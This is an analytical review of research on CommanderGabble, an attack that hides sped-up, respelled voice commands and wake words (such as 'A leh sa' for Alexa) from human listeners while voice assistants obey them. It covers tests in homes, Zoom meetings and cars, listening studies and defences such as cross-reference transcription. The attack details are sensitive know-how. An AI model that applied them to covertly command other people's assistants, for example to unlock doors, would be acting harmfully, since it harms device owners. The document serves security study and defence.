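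In *Speed Master*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues do make speed the deciding factor, but in a different kind of attack. They interfere with the training of software that identifies speakers, so that it works normally until someone plays a recording faster or slower than usual, and then names the wrong person. An attacker who can only send recordings to a finished recognizer can't plant such a mistake and has to find ones it already makes.

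## Loudspeaker tests in homes, online meetings and cars

An attacker who sends a file to a transcription service controls exactly what the recognizer receives. But to operate someone else's smart speaker, the attacker usually has to play the recording aloud, and the room changes the sound before it reaches the microphone. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) attributes the difficulty of over-the-air attacks to echo and noise from the loudspeaker and microphone. Both should degrade fast speech more than normal speech.

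### What a room does to fast speech

A microphone picks up the sound that comes straight from the loudspeaker, then weaker copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, model this as a convolution:

y(n) = Σ_k h(k) · x(n − k)

Here x is the recording, y is the sound at the microphone, and h is the room impulse response, which is what the microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker played a single click. Each h(k) is the strength of the echo that arrives k samples late, so echoes of each sound in the recording overlap the sounds after it.

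Echoes fade at the same rate however fast the speech is. If they take 400 milliseconds to fade by 60 decibels (dB), which is plausible for a furnished room, the echo of one sound fades by 12 dB during an 80-millisecond phoneme that follows it. At 3.0× speed, the phoneme lasts only 27 milliseconds and the echo fades by just 4 dB. The echo of a loud vowel could therefore drown out a quiet consonant that comes after it.

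Background noise also hides quiet sounds, such as the burst of a "t". Noise rises and falls, so a long sound often has a few frames in which it stands out, but a sound that lasts only three frames is less likely to have any. Distance makes both problems worse, because the direct sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the echoes and the noise stay roughly as loud.

### How the assistants were tested

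Zhang and colleagues tested CommanderGabble on Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana, using an Amazon Echo Dot, a Google Pixel 4 phone and a Lenovo laptop. They chose six commands for each of three settings and played each command's attack recording ten times to each assistant, for 540 trials in all. "Call my phone" appears in two settings, so only 17 of the 18 commands are distinct. A trial succeeded if the assistant carried out the command.

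In the household test, a small desktop loudspeaker played the recording near the assistant. In the online meeting test, the presenter put the recording in a PowerPoint slide and played it over Zoom. The same model of loudspeaker then played it beside another participant's assistant. In the car test, the built-in loudspeaker played the recording with the engine running and the assistant near the centre console. In their workshop slides, Zhang and colleagues give the distance between loudspeaker and assistant as 30 to 200 centimetres.

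An attacker also has to wake the assistant before giving it a command. The researchers respelled and sped up the wake-up words in the same way as the commands.

| Wake-up words | Attack phrase | Working playback rates |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay Google" | "kaye go oh" | 2.0× to 2.1× |
| "Alexa" | "A leh sa" | 2.0× to 2.2× |
| "Hey Cortana" | "hye core ta" | 2.0× to 2.5× |

These speeds, and those of the three command phrases the researchers published in full, are all in the lower half of the range they used for files. "Lu Two", for "Bluetooth", worked at 2.0× to 2.5×, the phrase for "Enable Tollway" at 2.0× to 2.3×, and the phrase for "Show me the back door camera" at 2.0×. Echo and noise may have ruled out higher speeds. Recordings this slow must depend heavily on the respelling to hide the command.

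Zhang and colleagues mark all three wake-up phrases as successful but don't report how often each one worked. It is also unclear whether every command trial began with a wake-up phrase. If a wake-up phrase and a command each worked 90% of the time, independently, the complete attack would work only 81% of the time. Bispham and colleagues combined nonsense wake-up phrases with nonsense commands, and few of the combinations ever worked through a loudspeaker.

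A distorted wake word must pass two checks on an Echo. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation model. A small program on the device scores each sound from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the wake word. The Echo wakes at scores above 0.57, or above 0.43 if it is playing music or in a call. It then sends the audio to Amazon, where a more powerful recognizer checks for the wake word again. If that check fails, the Echo's light goes off after a second or two and the command gets no response.

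An attacker can wake a smart speaker with a stranger's voice or a synthesized one, because manufacturers intend guests to be able to use the device.

### Success by setting

| Setting | Alexa | Google Assistant | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 57/60 (95%) | 58/60 (97%) | 56/60 (93%) |
| Online meeting | 55/60 (92%) | 56/60 (93%) | 54/60 (90%) |
| Car | 42/60 (70%) | 45/60 (75%) | 27/50 (54%) |

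Cortana's car result leaves out "Cancel Route", which it transcribed correctly but had no function for.

Zhang and colleagues give averages for the household and meeting tests but not for the car, so the car figures above come from adding up their results for individual commands. They acknowledge that the attacks succeeded less often in the car, but their abstract calls the attacks "consistently successful for all 18 chosen commands". Every command that an assistant supported worked at least four times in ten, but the attack failed on Cortana in nearly half the car trials, so "consistently" is a poor description.

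A 54% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can replay the recording. If the failures were independent, three attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But a recording that works poorly in a particular car may keep failing there, and each replay gives the people in the car another chance to notice. The assistant's response may also alert them, since an Echo lights up when it wakes and answers aloud.

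The meeting result is perhaps the most worrying, because the attacker didn't need to be near the victim. "Call my phone", the only command tested in both indoor settings, worked in 30 of 30 trials over Zoom and 29 of 30 in the household, even though Zoom's compression and the transmission over the internet could have destroyed the details that the attack needs. One presenter could also reach every participant who has an assistant within range of their speakers.

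### Why longer commands usually did better

The next table combines the three assistants and groups the commands by length.

| Setting | One word | Two or three words | Four or more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | "Stop" 30/30; "Continue" 30/30 | "Unlock the door" 23/30; "Call my phone" 29/30 | "Show me the back door camera" 29/30; "Turn off the light in living room" 30/30 |
| Online meeting | "Bluetooth" 24/30; "Location" 25/30 | "Call my phone" 30/30; "Recent messages" 26/30 | "Turn on the light" 30/30; "Set the alarm at 3am" 30/30 |
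| Car | "News" 16/30; "Home" 17/30 | "Enable Tollway" 18/30; "Cancel Route" 16/20 | "How long will it take to drive to library" 22/30; "What is my current location" 25/30 |
| All settings | 142/180 (79%) | 142/170 (84%) | 166/180 (92%) |

Zhang and colleagues think longer commands did better because they give the language model more context. This seems reasonable, since a recognizer that has identified "What is my current" has a good chance of predicting "location" even if engine noise masks half the word. The full command, "What is my current location", worked as often in the car as "Location" alone did in the much quieter meeting.

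Context can't be the whole explanation, because medium-length commands, not long ones, did best in the file tests. The difference in scoring is probably the reason. A transcription service had to get every word right, while an assistant only had to take the right action, which it can often do from an imperfect transcript. The extra words in a long command therefore give an assistant context without adding as much risk of failure as they do for a transcription service.

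The attack phrase for "Enable Tollway", "eh en a abe bah ul tow ole", may be an example. It covers "enable toll" but has nothing for "way", so either the assistants filled in the rest or "enable toll" was enough.

The household results don't follow the pattern. Both one-word commands worked every time, while "Unlock the door" failed in seven of 30 trials. "Stop" may be a special case on Alexa because Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo's wake-word program also detects "Stop" to interrupt a response. If the Echo Dot works the same way, that command may not have needed the main recognizer. With only two commands in each group, one unusually easy or difficult phrase can change the result considerably.

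### Is noise to blame for the drop in the car?

Zhang and colleagues blame engine and outside noise for the lower success in the car. Noise is probably at least part of the reason, since one-word commands worked in 109 of 120 indoor trials (91%) but only 33 of 60 in the car (55%).

The researchers didn't play any of the indoor commands in the car. "News" and "Home" might have been difficult anywhere. The car tests also used a different loudspeaker. Some of the software was different too, because Google Assistant ran through Android Auto and Alexa ran in a special car mode. To find out how much noise matters, the researchers could have played "Call my phone" in all three settings, or played engine noise at several volumes in one room.

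There is also no over-the-air result for ordinary commands, which Carlini and colleagues found that assistants don't always recognize over background noise either. An attack that worked 70% of the time in this car would be about as good as normal speech if Alexa understood 75% of that speech, but 30 percentage points worse if Alexa understood all of it. Testing plain commands at the same high speed would also be useful, because it would show whether respelling still helps once the sound has crossed a room.

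Zhang and colleagues reported noise levels of 15 to 20 dB in the household, about the same in the meeting, and around 60 dB in the car. The indoor levels are strangely low, since a quiet living room is usually more like 30 to 40 dB and 15 to 20 dB is closer to a recording studio. Taken literally, the figures mean that the noise in the car had at least 10,000 times the power of the noise indoors. The indoor figure may be a measurement error, or it may describe something else, such as how much louder the speech was than the noise. If it is correct, the attack would probably do worse in a home with a television on or people talking.

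The researchers describe the noise but not how loudly they played the recordings, so the ratio of speech to noise is unknown. They also don't break the results down by distance. The direct sound is about 16 dB weaker at 200 centimetres than at 30, so an attack could be almost perfect at one distance and unreliable at the other. An attacker who hides a loudspeaker would often have to put it more than 200 centimetres away.

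The 540 trials provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 17 different commands. Even the success rate of a single recording is uncertain: if it works in seven of ten trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The indoor results are good evidence that some recordings work repeatedly on all three assistants, but much weaker evidence that 95% of new recordings would work in an ordinary home.

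### Waking an Echo with "an elector"

The TSMAE developers also tried an over-the-air attack. They altered the timing of the phrase "an elector" and used it to wake an Amazon Echo. They report that it worked from more than 7 metres away with only a small loudspeaker.

Seven metres is over three times the longest distance in the CommanderGabble tests, and the direct sound is about 11 dB weaker there than at 2 metres. The result is a little surprising because TSMAE depends on changes to the timing of short segments, which echo should blur. The test suggests that at least one such recording can still work when played across a room.

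A maximum distance doesn't show how often the attack worked, though, and waking an assistant is much easier than giving it a command, because the wake-word program only has to decide whether a sound resembles one of a few words. *LeakyPick* (2020) reports 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot, some of which sounded very different from "Alexa". "An elector" has the L, EH and K of "Alexa" in the same order, so it might well wake an Echo with no change in timing. Playing the unaltered phrase from the same distance would show whether it does.

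The *LeakyPick* count includes words that passed only one of the two checks, the one on the device. If "an elector" also passed only that check, the Echo would light up and send a second or two of audio to Amazon, which would be a small breach of privacy. It wouldn't carry out a command that followed, such as one to open the door.

### What has happened to the assistants since

Microsoft retired its Cortana voice assistant app for Windows in spring 2023 and the last related features, in Outlook's mobile app, in June 2024, according to the company's *End of support for Cortana*.

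Google is replacing Assistant with Gemini, which is built on a large language model. Digital Trends' *Google Assistant finally has a shutdown date, and it’s only weeks away* gives 4 September 2026 as the start date for phones and for cars that use Android Auto. The change covers both versions that Zhang and colleagues tested. Dotekomanie's *Sjednocování ekosystému Googlu* (2026) reports that the switch on phones had taken place by November. Assistant remains on some smart speakers and displays until 2 August 2027, according to Droid Life's *Google Officially Killing Off Nest App and Google Assistant on Home Devices* (2026). Cars with Google's software built in are on a separate schedule.

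The system behind the Alexa name has changed. Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Tech Digest's *Amazon officially launches Alexa+ across US* (2026) describes it as an entirely new architecture that uses Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon upgraded some Echo devices without asking their owners, though Storyboard18's *Amazon auto-upgrades Echo devices to Alexa Plus, leaving users divided* notes that owners could switch back by voice.

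CommanderGabble has not been independently replicated, so it is hard to say how the new assistants would respond to its recordings. News reports describe how they interpret requests but don't explain how they turn sound into text, and the wake-word program may not have changed much. A language model could help the attacker by working out the intended meaning of a garbled transcript. The Decoder's *Google will shut down Google Assistant starting September 2026* contrasts the predictable old Assistant with a probabilistic model. A recording that worked ten times out of ten on the old Assistant might get varying responses from the new model. Gemini might also treat "rode Cass" as the start of a conversation, or ask the speaker to repeat it.

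A successful attack could now do more damage. The assistants in the 2021 tests set alarms and switched lights on and off, while Alexa+ can book restaurants, order rides and arrange home repairs. Some of these tasks presumably need confirmation, so an attacker would have to hide a second command from the listener.

Sound from televisions already wakes smart speakers by accident. Schönherr and colleagues played television programmes, news and other recordings to 11 speakers and found hundreds of false triggers. Amazon keeps acoustic fingerprints of advertisements so that Echo devices will ignore them. If a wake word is broadcast on live television, Amazon's servers detect that many devices have woken to the same sound at once and signal them to stop. This could also limit an attack hidden in a popular broadcast, but a recording played in one car or one small meeting wouldn't wake enough devices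 for the servers to detect it.

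## Listening tests of the attack recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people understand the attack recordings with 28 volunteers aged 25 to 40, all fluent in English and 18 of them native speakers of American English. The volunteers heard CommanderGabble's recordings of the 18 commands from the loudspeaker tests and the three wake-up phrases. They also heard the same commands and phrases in their ordinary wording, synthesized at the same playback rates. After each recording, they said whether they had identified any meaning and, if so, wrote it down. The order was random, and nobody told them the commands beforehand.

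None of the volunteers understood any attack recording. The WER and PER were above 0.5 for every recording, and more than half of these error rates were at least 1. A blank answer would score 1 because every word is missing, so in many cases the volunteers did no better on average than if they had written nothing.

Some of the high word error rates are due to short targets, though. Seven of the 21 targets are single words, such as "Stop" and "Alexa", and any wrong answer to one of these gives a WER of at least 1. Someone who heard "Stop" as "top" would score as badly as someone who heard nothing. The PER is a fairer measure of this near miss, at 0.25.

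It is unclear how many people heard each recording. According to the paper, each volunteer listened to 18 recordings, which were the attack and plain versions of three wake-up phrases and six commands. In their workshop slides, Zhang and colleagues say each volunteer listened to all 42 recordings. Both could be true if everyone did a round of 18 for each of the three settings (household, meeting and car) and heard the wake-up phrases again each time. If each volunteer did only one round, about nine people heard each command.

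If none of 28 people understand a recording, the share of similar people who would understand it could plausibly be as high as 10%. If none of nine people understand it, the share could be as high as 28%. At 28%, an attacker would run a considerable risk that someone in a room of several people would understand the recording.

### Recordings selected for being hard to understand

A recording passes CommanderGabble's listening check only if its WER and PER both exceed 0.5. The finding that every attack recording scored above 0.5 therefore partly follows from the selection rule.

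How much this check affected the results depends on who did the listening, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain. If they used the same 28 volunteers' answers, no recording in the final set could have scored below 0.5. If they used other listeners, the 28 volunteers provided a second test. Recordings that had barely passed the first by luck would often have scored below 0.5 in the second, and none did. Either way, scores of 1 or more are better evidence that the recordings were hard to understand, because the check didn't require them.

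The threshold is also lenient. If someone hears "Unlock the door" as gibberish ending in "door", the WER is 0.67 and the PER is 0.70, so the recording passes, even though hearing "door" might well be enough to make that person check the lock.

Selection also affects the comparison with plain fast speech. Each attack recording had a higher WER and PER than the plain recording of the same command, which Zhang and colleagues take as proof that respelling makes commands harder to understand. They are probably right, but only the attack recordings had to be hard to understand to be included in the test. They also don't publish the error rates for the plain recordings, so readers can't tell how much respelling contributed. Its contribution would be large if those rates averaged 0.2 but small if they averaged 0.9, because speed alone would then have nearly hidden the commands.

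The test had no attack phrases at normal speed, so it can't directly measure the effect of speed, but the phoneme error rates (PER) provide indirect evidence. The attack phrase for "Alexa" is "A leh sa", which leaves out the K and may change the first vowel. Someone who heard it perfectly would have a PER of at most 2/6, or about 0.33. The actual PER was above 0.5, so the volunteers must often have misheard the attack phrase itself, and speed is the most likely reason. This is a little surprising at 2.0× to 2.2×, since young listeners usually follow clear sentences well at those speeds, but a single unfamiliar phrase offers no context.

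Each volunteer heard both the plain and attack versions of every command in random order, so the plain version would come first about half the time. Nobody recognized the attack version of "Unlock the door", even though anyone who had already understood the plain version had a clue to it.

The volunteers are less representative of the people an attacker might meet. Ten of the 28 weren't native speakers of American English, and they may have raised the average error rates because fast speech is harder to understand in a second language. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention including anyone with long practice at listening to fast synthetic speech, such as a blind person who uses a screen reader.

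### Easier questions than "What did you hear?"

Writing down a garbled sentence is difficult, and a person who catches part of it may prefer to write nothing. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that transcription tests underestimate what people understand. They asked people easier questions about a type of hidden command that earlier listeners had almost never transcribed correctly.

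Lepori and Firestone used Carlini and colleagues' white-box algorithm rather than a fast-speech attack. The algorithm shortens phonemes but also removes much of the acoustic detail that people rely on. The researchers chose the version without corrections for loudspeaker playback, to make the recordings as hard to understand as possible.

The researchers ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance. About 77% of the participants passed the attention and sound checks, and the results remained statistically significant when the analysis also included those who failed. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

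| Experiment | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hear a clip played forwards and the same clip backwards, and choose which one contains English | 70.6% |
| 2 | Hear one clip, forwards or backwards, and decide whether it is speech | 62.2% |
| 3 | Hear a familiar phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and choose the missing word | 67.6% |
| 4 | Do the same, but see the two words only after the clip has finished | 67.8% |
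| 5 | Hear a sum, such as "six minus two", and choose the answer | 64.6% |

In the first two experiments, people could often tell that the clips were speech. The 54 clips were mostly sayings and quotations. Playing a clip backwards keeps its length, loudness and frequencies, so listeners had to use the order of the sounds. They didn't need to understand any words, since a natural rise and fall of the voice could have been enough. In a repeat of Experiment 1 with clearer reminders about the attention checks, accuracy fell to 63.8%.

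Experiments 3 and 4 required some understanding of words. Experiment 4 hid the two options until the end so that people couldn't use them to work out the phrase and then replay the clip to listen for it. Accuracy was 69.8% when people played the clip only once, so replaying doesn't explain the result. However, hearing just "crying" could be enough to choose "milk".

Lepori and Firestone designed Experiment 5 to require understanding the whole message, but a person who caught only "minus" could still do better than chance by choosing the smaller answer. They therefore looked separately at sums where that strategy would give the wrong answer, and accuracy on those sums was 67.8%. Other partial clues could still have helped (hearing "minus one" makes a larger answer more likely), but the result is hard to explain unless people understood a good part of some sums.

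All five results are well above chance but far from full understanding. If people knew the missing word in some trials of Experiment 3 and guessed in the rest, 67.6% correct means that they knew it about 35% of the time. The phrases in that experiment may have been easier than average, because the researchers chose the 20 that people had most often classified correctly in Experiment 2. None of the five tasks involved transcription, so the comparison with transcription relies on Carlini and colleagues' listeners, who heard different phrases. Lepori and Firestone say more cautiously in the journal version, *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2022), that people "can sometimes" show understanding of such clips.

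In a similar test of CommanderGabble, listeners could choose which of two commands they had just heard. A listener who picks up "rode Cass" may not think of "broadcast" unprompted but would probably choose it over "unlock the door". If so, the finding that nobody understood the recordings depends partly on what listeners were asked. But they might also do no better than chance.

Listeners who can't transcribe a hidden command may also fail to pick it from a list. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* describes a test of six recordings that conceal commands in other sound, with 25 participants for each. Participants heard the recording three times. They said first whether anything was abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and finally which of eight phrases it contained. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the three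 or so expected from guessing. This result is much more convincing than a failed transcription, because the participants knew that the recording contained a voice and the right phrase was among their choices.

### How knowing the words changes what people hear

Distorted speech can become clear once the listener knows what it says, and Abdullah and colleagues warn of this effect in their samples. The effect is a form of priming, in which listeners match the sounds against what they expect to hear. Zhang and colleagues kept the commands secret for this reason.

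A real user knows more about what to expect than these unprepared volunteers, but less than a person who has read the text. Someone with a smart speaker knows its wake word and probably a few dozen common commands, but doesn't know which command is coming or that an attack is under way. Lepori and Firestone's listeners were in a roughly similar position in Experiment 5. They knew that every clip would contain two single-digit numbers and either "plus" or "minus", and they could solve some of the sums. "Dial 911" uses a similarly small vocabulary. "Alexa" must be one of the most familiar words in a house with an Echo, so testing people who don't own one could underestimate how many owners would recognize "A leh sa".

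The voice assistant's reply may also reveal the command. If it says that it is unlocking the door, the listener learns what the gibberish meant. That is too late to prevent the first command, but the listener may recognize the command when the attacker plays the same recording again.

Telling people that a recording says "unlock the door" primes some of them to hear those words whether or not they are there. A fairer test would give listeners a list of common commands, mix the attack recordings with gibberish that contains no command, and count false reports as well as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire and recordings are public, so this would be fairly easy.

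### Noticing a recording and reacting to it

The CommanderGabble test measured only whether listeners understood the commands. A person who doesn't understand a command may still notice something odd and be able to stop the assistant in time. The recordings sound like bursts of gibberish, so anyone in a quiet living room would presumably notice them. In an online meeting, people might mistake one for a connection fault.

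Research on other audio attacks shows that listeners can notice something odd in a recording without understanding the hidden command. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a test in which people heard ordinary songs and attack recordings and labeled each as normal, noisy or containing background speech. When the paper's own attack recordings were played through loudspeakers, listeners labeled them normal 13% of the time, noisy 72% of the time, and background speech 15% of the time. They recognized fewer than 4% of the commands, even after a second hearing. The attack therefore concealed the words well but did poorly at avoiding suspicion.

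The average WER was 94% with loudspeakers but 72% with headphones, which suggests that people recognized more of the command through headphones. Zhang and colleagues don't say which their volunteers used.

The question listeners are asked affects whether they notice an attack as much as whether they understand it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports that people who heard one recording at a time didn't find the attack recordings noisier than clean ones. When they heard both versions side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time. A victim has no clean version for comparison, so the first test is closer to a real attack. But people got better at telling the recordings apart during the experiment, and a household that hears repeated attacks might improve too.

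TSMAE needs a different listening test because its recordings are supposed to sound like ordinary sentences. Its developers' online summary and samples include no listener results. The summary describes the sentences as meaningful and benign, which is true of the text but not necessarily of what people hear. If the new timing makes the recognizer miss parts of "An old pen of the doctor", a listener may miss them too and hear something close to "Open the door". A test would have to show which sentence people hear and whether the uneven timing bothers them.

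Attacks that add faint noise to ordinary speech have the same aim, and one listening test of them shows what a good result would look like. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners transcribed the ordinary sentence correctly every time and in the vast majority of cases heard none of the target words. Many still noticed the noise. They judged 82% of the original recordings clean, but only 36% of the attack recordings designed to hide the noise from human hearing. TSMAE adds no noise, so listeners might judge more of its recordings clean, but they could notice its odd timing instead.

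None of these studies measured whether people can react in time. Vaidya and colleagues point out that hearing a command normally lets the owner detect an intruder and respond. They imagine someone in a lift whose phone is listening for commands while a strange sound plays. The owner may notice the sound but have no reason to connect it with the phone.

Even an owner who makes the connection has little time to respond. "Unlock the door" lasts only about 0.4 seconds at 2.0×, though the respelled version may take somewhat longer. The owner would have to realize what was happening and cancel the command or mute the microphone before the assistant acted, probably within a second or two. Missing that window hardly matters for a light or an alarm, because the owner can undo the command. An owner who noticed the sound and saw the speaker light up could also relock a door, but someone in the next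 room might not know it was unlocked.

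## Tests of defences, and what they show about transfer

A person who hears a strange sound has only a second or two to stop a voice assistant, so a useful defence has to work without human help. Zhang and colleagues proposed two automatic defences against CommanderGabble and tested one of them. Their test also provides the best evidence on transfer, or whether a recording made for one recognizer works on another.

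### Asking a second service

The defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, cross-reference transcription (xRef), relies on recognizers making different mistakes. When the target service transcribes a recording as a valid command, xRef sends the same audio to one or more reference services. If any of them returns different text, xRef blocks the command. The researchers expected xRef not to block ordinary users' commands, because the services agreed on commands at up to 1.9× speed and disagreed only above that.

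They ran 100 attack recordings through each pair of the four transcription services.

| Services compared | Attack recordings flagged |
|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | 99% |
| Amazon and Microsoft | 98% |
| Amazon and IBM | 98% |
| Google and Microsoft | 100% |
| Google and IBM | 100% |
| Microsoft and IBM | 95% |

The average is 98.3%. xRef flagged every recording when it used two or three reference services, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a true rate as low as 97%.

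To check for false alarms, the researchers synthesized the 100 commands in their ordinary wording at ten speeds from 1.0× to 1.9×. The services agreed on all of them, so xRef would have blocked none. Such complete agreement is almost implausible. The commands contain at least 267 words, so the four services together transcribed more than 10,000 words without a disagreement. The researchers don't define agreement, but they presumably ignored differences like "3am" and "3:00 AM".

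xRef would wrongly block more commands from real users than from a clear synthesized voice. Suppose each service gets 5% of words wrong and the errors are independent. When the target service transcribes a four-word command correctly, one reference service would still disagree about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). With two reference services, the figure rises to about 34%, because xRef blocks a command if either one disagrees.

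A less strict comparison can reduce false alarms. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) had already built a similar defence for DeepSpeech in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their system converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, scores how similar the codes are, and uses a trained classifier to detect attacks from the scores. They tested it on 2,400 ordinary recordings of audiobooks and 2,400 attack recordings with added noise. The false-alarm rate was between 0.25% and 1.71% with one reference recognizer, and fell to 0.04% with three because the classifier combined all the scores. The reference recognizer has to be good, though. The system's accuracy fell below 80% with Kaldi, which made many mistakes on ordinary speech.

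Comparing how transcripts sound is a poor defence against CommanderGabble. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and DeepSpeech outputs "A sight for sore eyes". Google and Amazon both returned the real sentence, which sounds nothing like the false one. But if a reference service transcribed "rode Cass" while the target returned "broadcast", the two would sound alike, and a lenient comparison might let the command through. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has trouble when the spoken text closely resembles the command. CommanderGabble's phrases and TSMAE's sentences are both designed to resemble the command. A strict comparison would catch more of these attacks but block more ordinary users.

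### Ordinary speech faster than 1.9×

Zhang and colleagues didn't test xRef on ordinary commands above 1.9×, the speeds at which they say the services diverge, so it's unclear whether xRef detects attacks or just fast speech.

The paper's own file tests suggest that xRef would flag many ordinary commands. At attack speeds, the services transcribed plain commands perfectly only 28% of the time. If their errors were independent, a reference service would disagree with the target on about 72% of the plain commands that the target got right. The real figure is probably lower because some commands are easy for every service. In the small comparison of nine plain fast commands, however, xRef with Amazon or IBM as the reference would have rejected all five correct transcriptions from Google and Microsoft, assuming that every service received the same recordings.

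The researchers had already submitted plain fast commands to all four services, so they could probably have calculated this false-alarm rate without making new recordings.

Few people talk to a smart speaker this fast. A voice that normally runs at 4 syllables per second reaches 7.6 at 1.9×, and Janse's speaker could read faster than that and still be intelligible. So some fast talkers would exceed the tested range, at least when in a hurry. Someone who can't speak and uses a speech synthesizer at a high rate might exceed it with every command. People with accents that recognizers handle badly could face false alarms even at normal speed, because the services make more errors on their speech and so may disagree more often.

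### Delay, money and privacy

An assistant that uses xRef must wait for the slowest reference service before it acts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each added service may lengthen the delay. The assistant's maker would also have to pay for at least one extra transcription of every command, even though nearly all commands would be harmless.

The loss of privacy may be harder to accept. A customer who has agreed to send recordings to Amazon hasn't necessarily agreed to send them to Google and Microsoft too. People already worry about what happens to their speech when recognizers process it. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) even proposes using adversarial audio to protect conversations from automatic transcription.

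The manufacturer could avoid sending audio elsewhere by running a second recognizer itself, but the two would need to make different mistakes. Many companies start from the same public model, such as Whisper, and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made attack recordings on public models by adding faint noise, then tested them on fine-tuned versions they hadn't used to make the recordings. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. These attacks were untargeted, so two related recognizers might still have produced different wrong text, which xRef would flag. But the result is a good reason not to choose a reference model closely related to the target.

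### Why a recording made for one service rarely works on another

If two services both return the target command, their transcripts match and xRef raises no alarm. This happened for at most 5 of the 100 recordings with any pair of services, even though the attack's success rate averaged 90% across the four services. If one set of 100 recordings had a 90% success rate on each of two services, at least 80 would have worked on both, and xRef could have flagged at most 20.

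The attacker must therefore have needed different recordings for different services, so only the method is universal. Anyone using it still has to know which recognizer the victim uses and be able to test recordings on it.

The paper gives the same detection rate for each pair of services regardless of which one is the reference. For example, the rate for Amazon's service with Google's as the reference is the same as the rate for Google's with Amazon's as the reference. Separate sets of recordings would be unlikely to produce such matches for every pair. The researchers may have combined the results in both directions, or run a single set of 100 recordings through all four services. In the second case, some comparisons involved recordings made for neither service, and a disagreement between two wrong transcripts would have counted as a detection. That would make xRef's detection rate less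 meaningful, but it wouldn't change the conclusion about transfer, since matching transcripts would still have been rare.

The loudspeaker tests seem to contradict this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues list three attack phrases that worked on Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana. One of them, "sho me bad ack dawe orr cam murr", is listed at only one speed, 2.0×, so the same recording may well have worked on all three assistants. Their listening test also used one attack recording for each command, rather than one for each assistant.

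The way the researchers counted success is probably part of the explanation. An assistant only has to take the right action, while xRef flags even one wrong word. If one service returned "show me the back door camera" and another "show me back door camera", xRef would block a command that both assistants might have carried out. The exact text rarely transfers, but the meaning could transfer more often. Publishing the reference services' transcripts would help show whether it does.

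Speed may also matter. The loudspeaker phrases worked at 2.0× to 2.5×, close to the speeds at which the services still agree, while the recordings for transcription services could run at up to 3.0×. If two services accept the same phrase at different speeds, the phrase would transfer but the recording would not. Assistants may also favour common commands more strongly than general transcription services do, and the three published phrases may be among the best. My guess is that the scoring accounts for more of the difference than the speed does.

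Even if a command transfers, the wake-up phrase won't. "A leh sa" may wake an Echo, but there is no reason to expect it to wake a phone that responds to "Okay Google".

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, found that most attempts to transfer recordings made by gradient-based optimization had failed, though attacks based on signal processing can transfer. The signal-processing attacks of Abdullah and colleagues change information that many recognizers discard in the same way. CommanderGabble depends on a recognizer's particular mistakes, so it's less surprising that its recordings don't transfer well.

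*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that transfer may depend more on how robust the altered sound is than on how similar the recognizers are. It cites CommanderSong, an attack hidden in music. Its recordings transferred from Kaldi to iFLYTEK after its makers had strengthened them against random noise. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't get attack recordings to work on two nearly identical versions of DeepSpeech. TSMAE's developers say their targeted attack is robust to changes of model version. If that holds up, it would distinguish the attack from those that add noise.

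xRef would be much weaker against recordings that transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on recordings made without regard to the reference services, so their results don't show how it would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

### Detecting fast speech directly

The second defence Zhang and colleagues propose would use a neural network to recognize fast speech by its shorter gaps within and between words. If a command contained too little silence, the assistant would alert the user and ask them to repeat it more slowly.

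They report no test of this idea. A detector that measures silence would need only one recognizer and wouldn't send recordings to other companies, but silence may not be the best measure. Compressing a recording evenly to 2.5× shortens its pauses but leaves them the same share of its length, so the detector would have to measure their absolute length. Many ordinary phrases have almost no silence between words, and a one-word command like "Stop" has no such gaps. Estimating syllables per second might work better.

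Either measure would also flag fast talkers, but this would be a minor problem because they could repeat the command. In an attack, the alert would help by telling the owner that the odd noise was directed at the assistant. TSMAE would be harder to catch this way because it speeds up some segments and slows down others, so the recording's average speed could be ordinary.

### Training recognizers on fast speech

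A more obvious defence is to make recognizers better at fast speech. Zhang and colleagues call this impractical because fast speech varies in rate, pitch and tone, and collecting enough samples would be difficult.

That objection is weak, because developers can speed up recordings they already have and reuse the transcripts, a technique called speed augmentation. *Deep Representation Decomposition for Rate-Invariant Speaker Verification* (2022) used time-scale modification to simulate different speaking rates for software that identifies speakers. Compressed recordings lack the slurring of hurried speech, but so do the attacks. Zhang and colleagues had themselves made plenty of fast recordings with an ordinary speech synthesizer.

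Developers commonly train recognizers on copies of the training audio at about 0.9× and 1.1× speed, which tends to reduce errors on ordinary speech slightly. Attacks use much higher speeds, so this benefit doesn't show how well training at 2.0× to 3.0× would work. Nobody seems to have tested such training against CommanderGabble or TSMAE.

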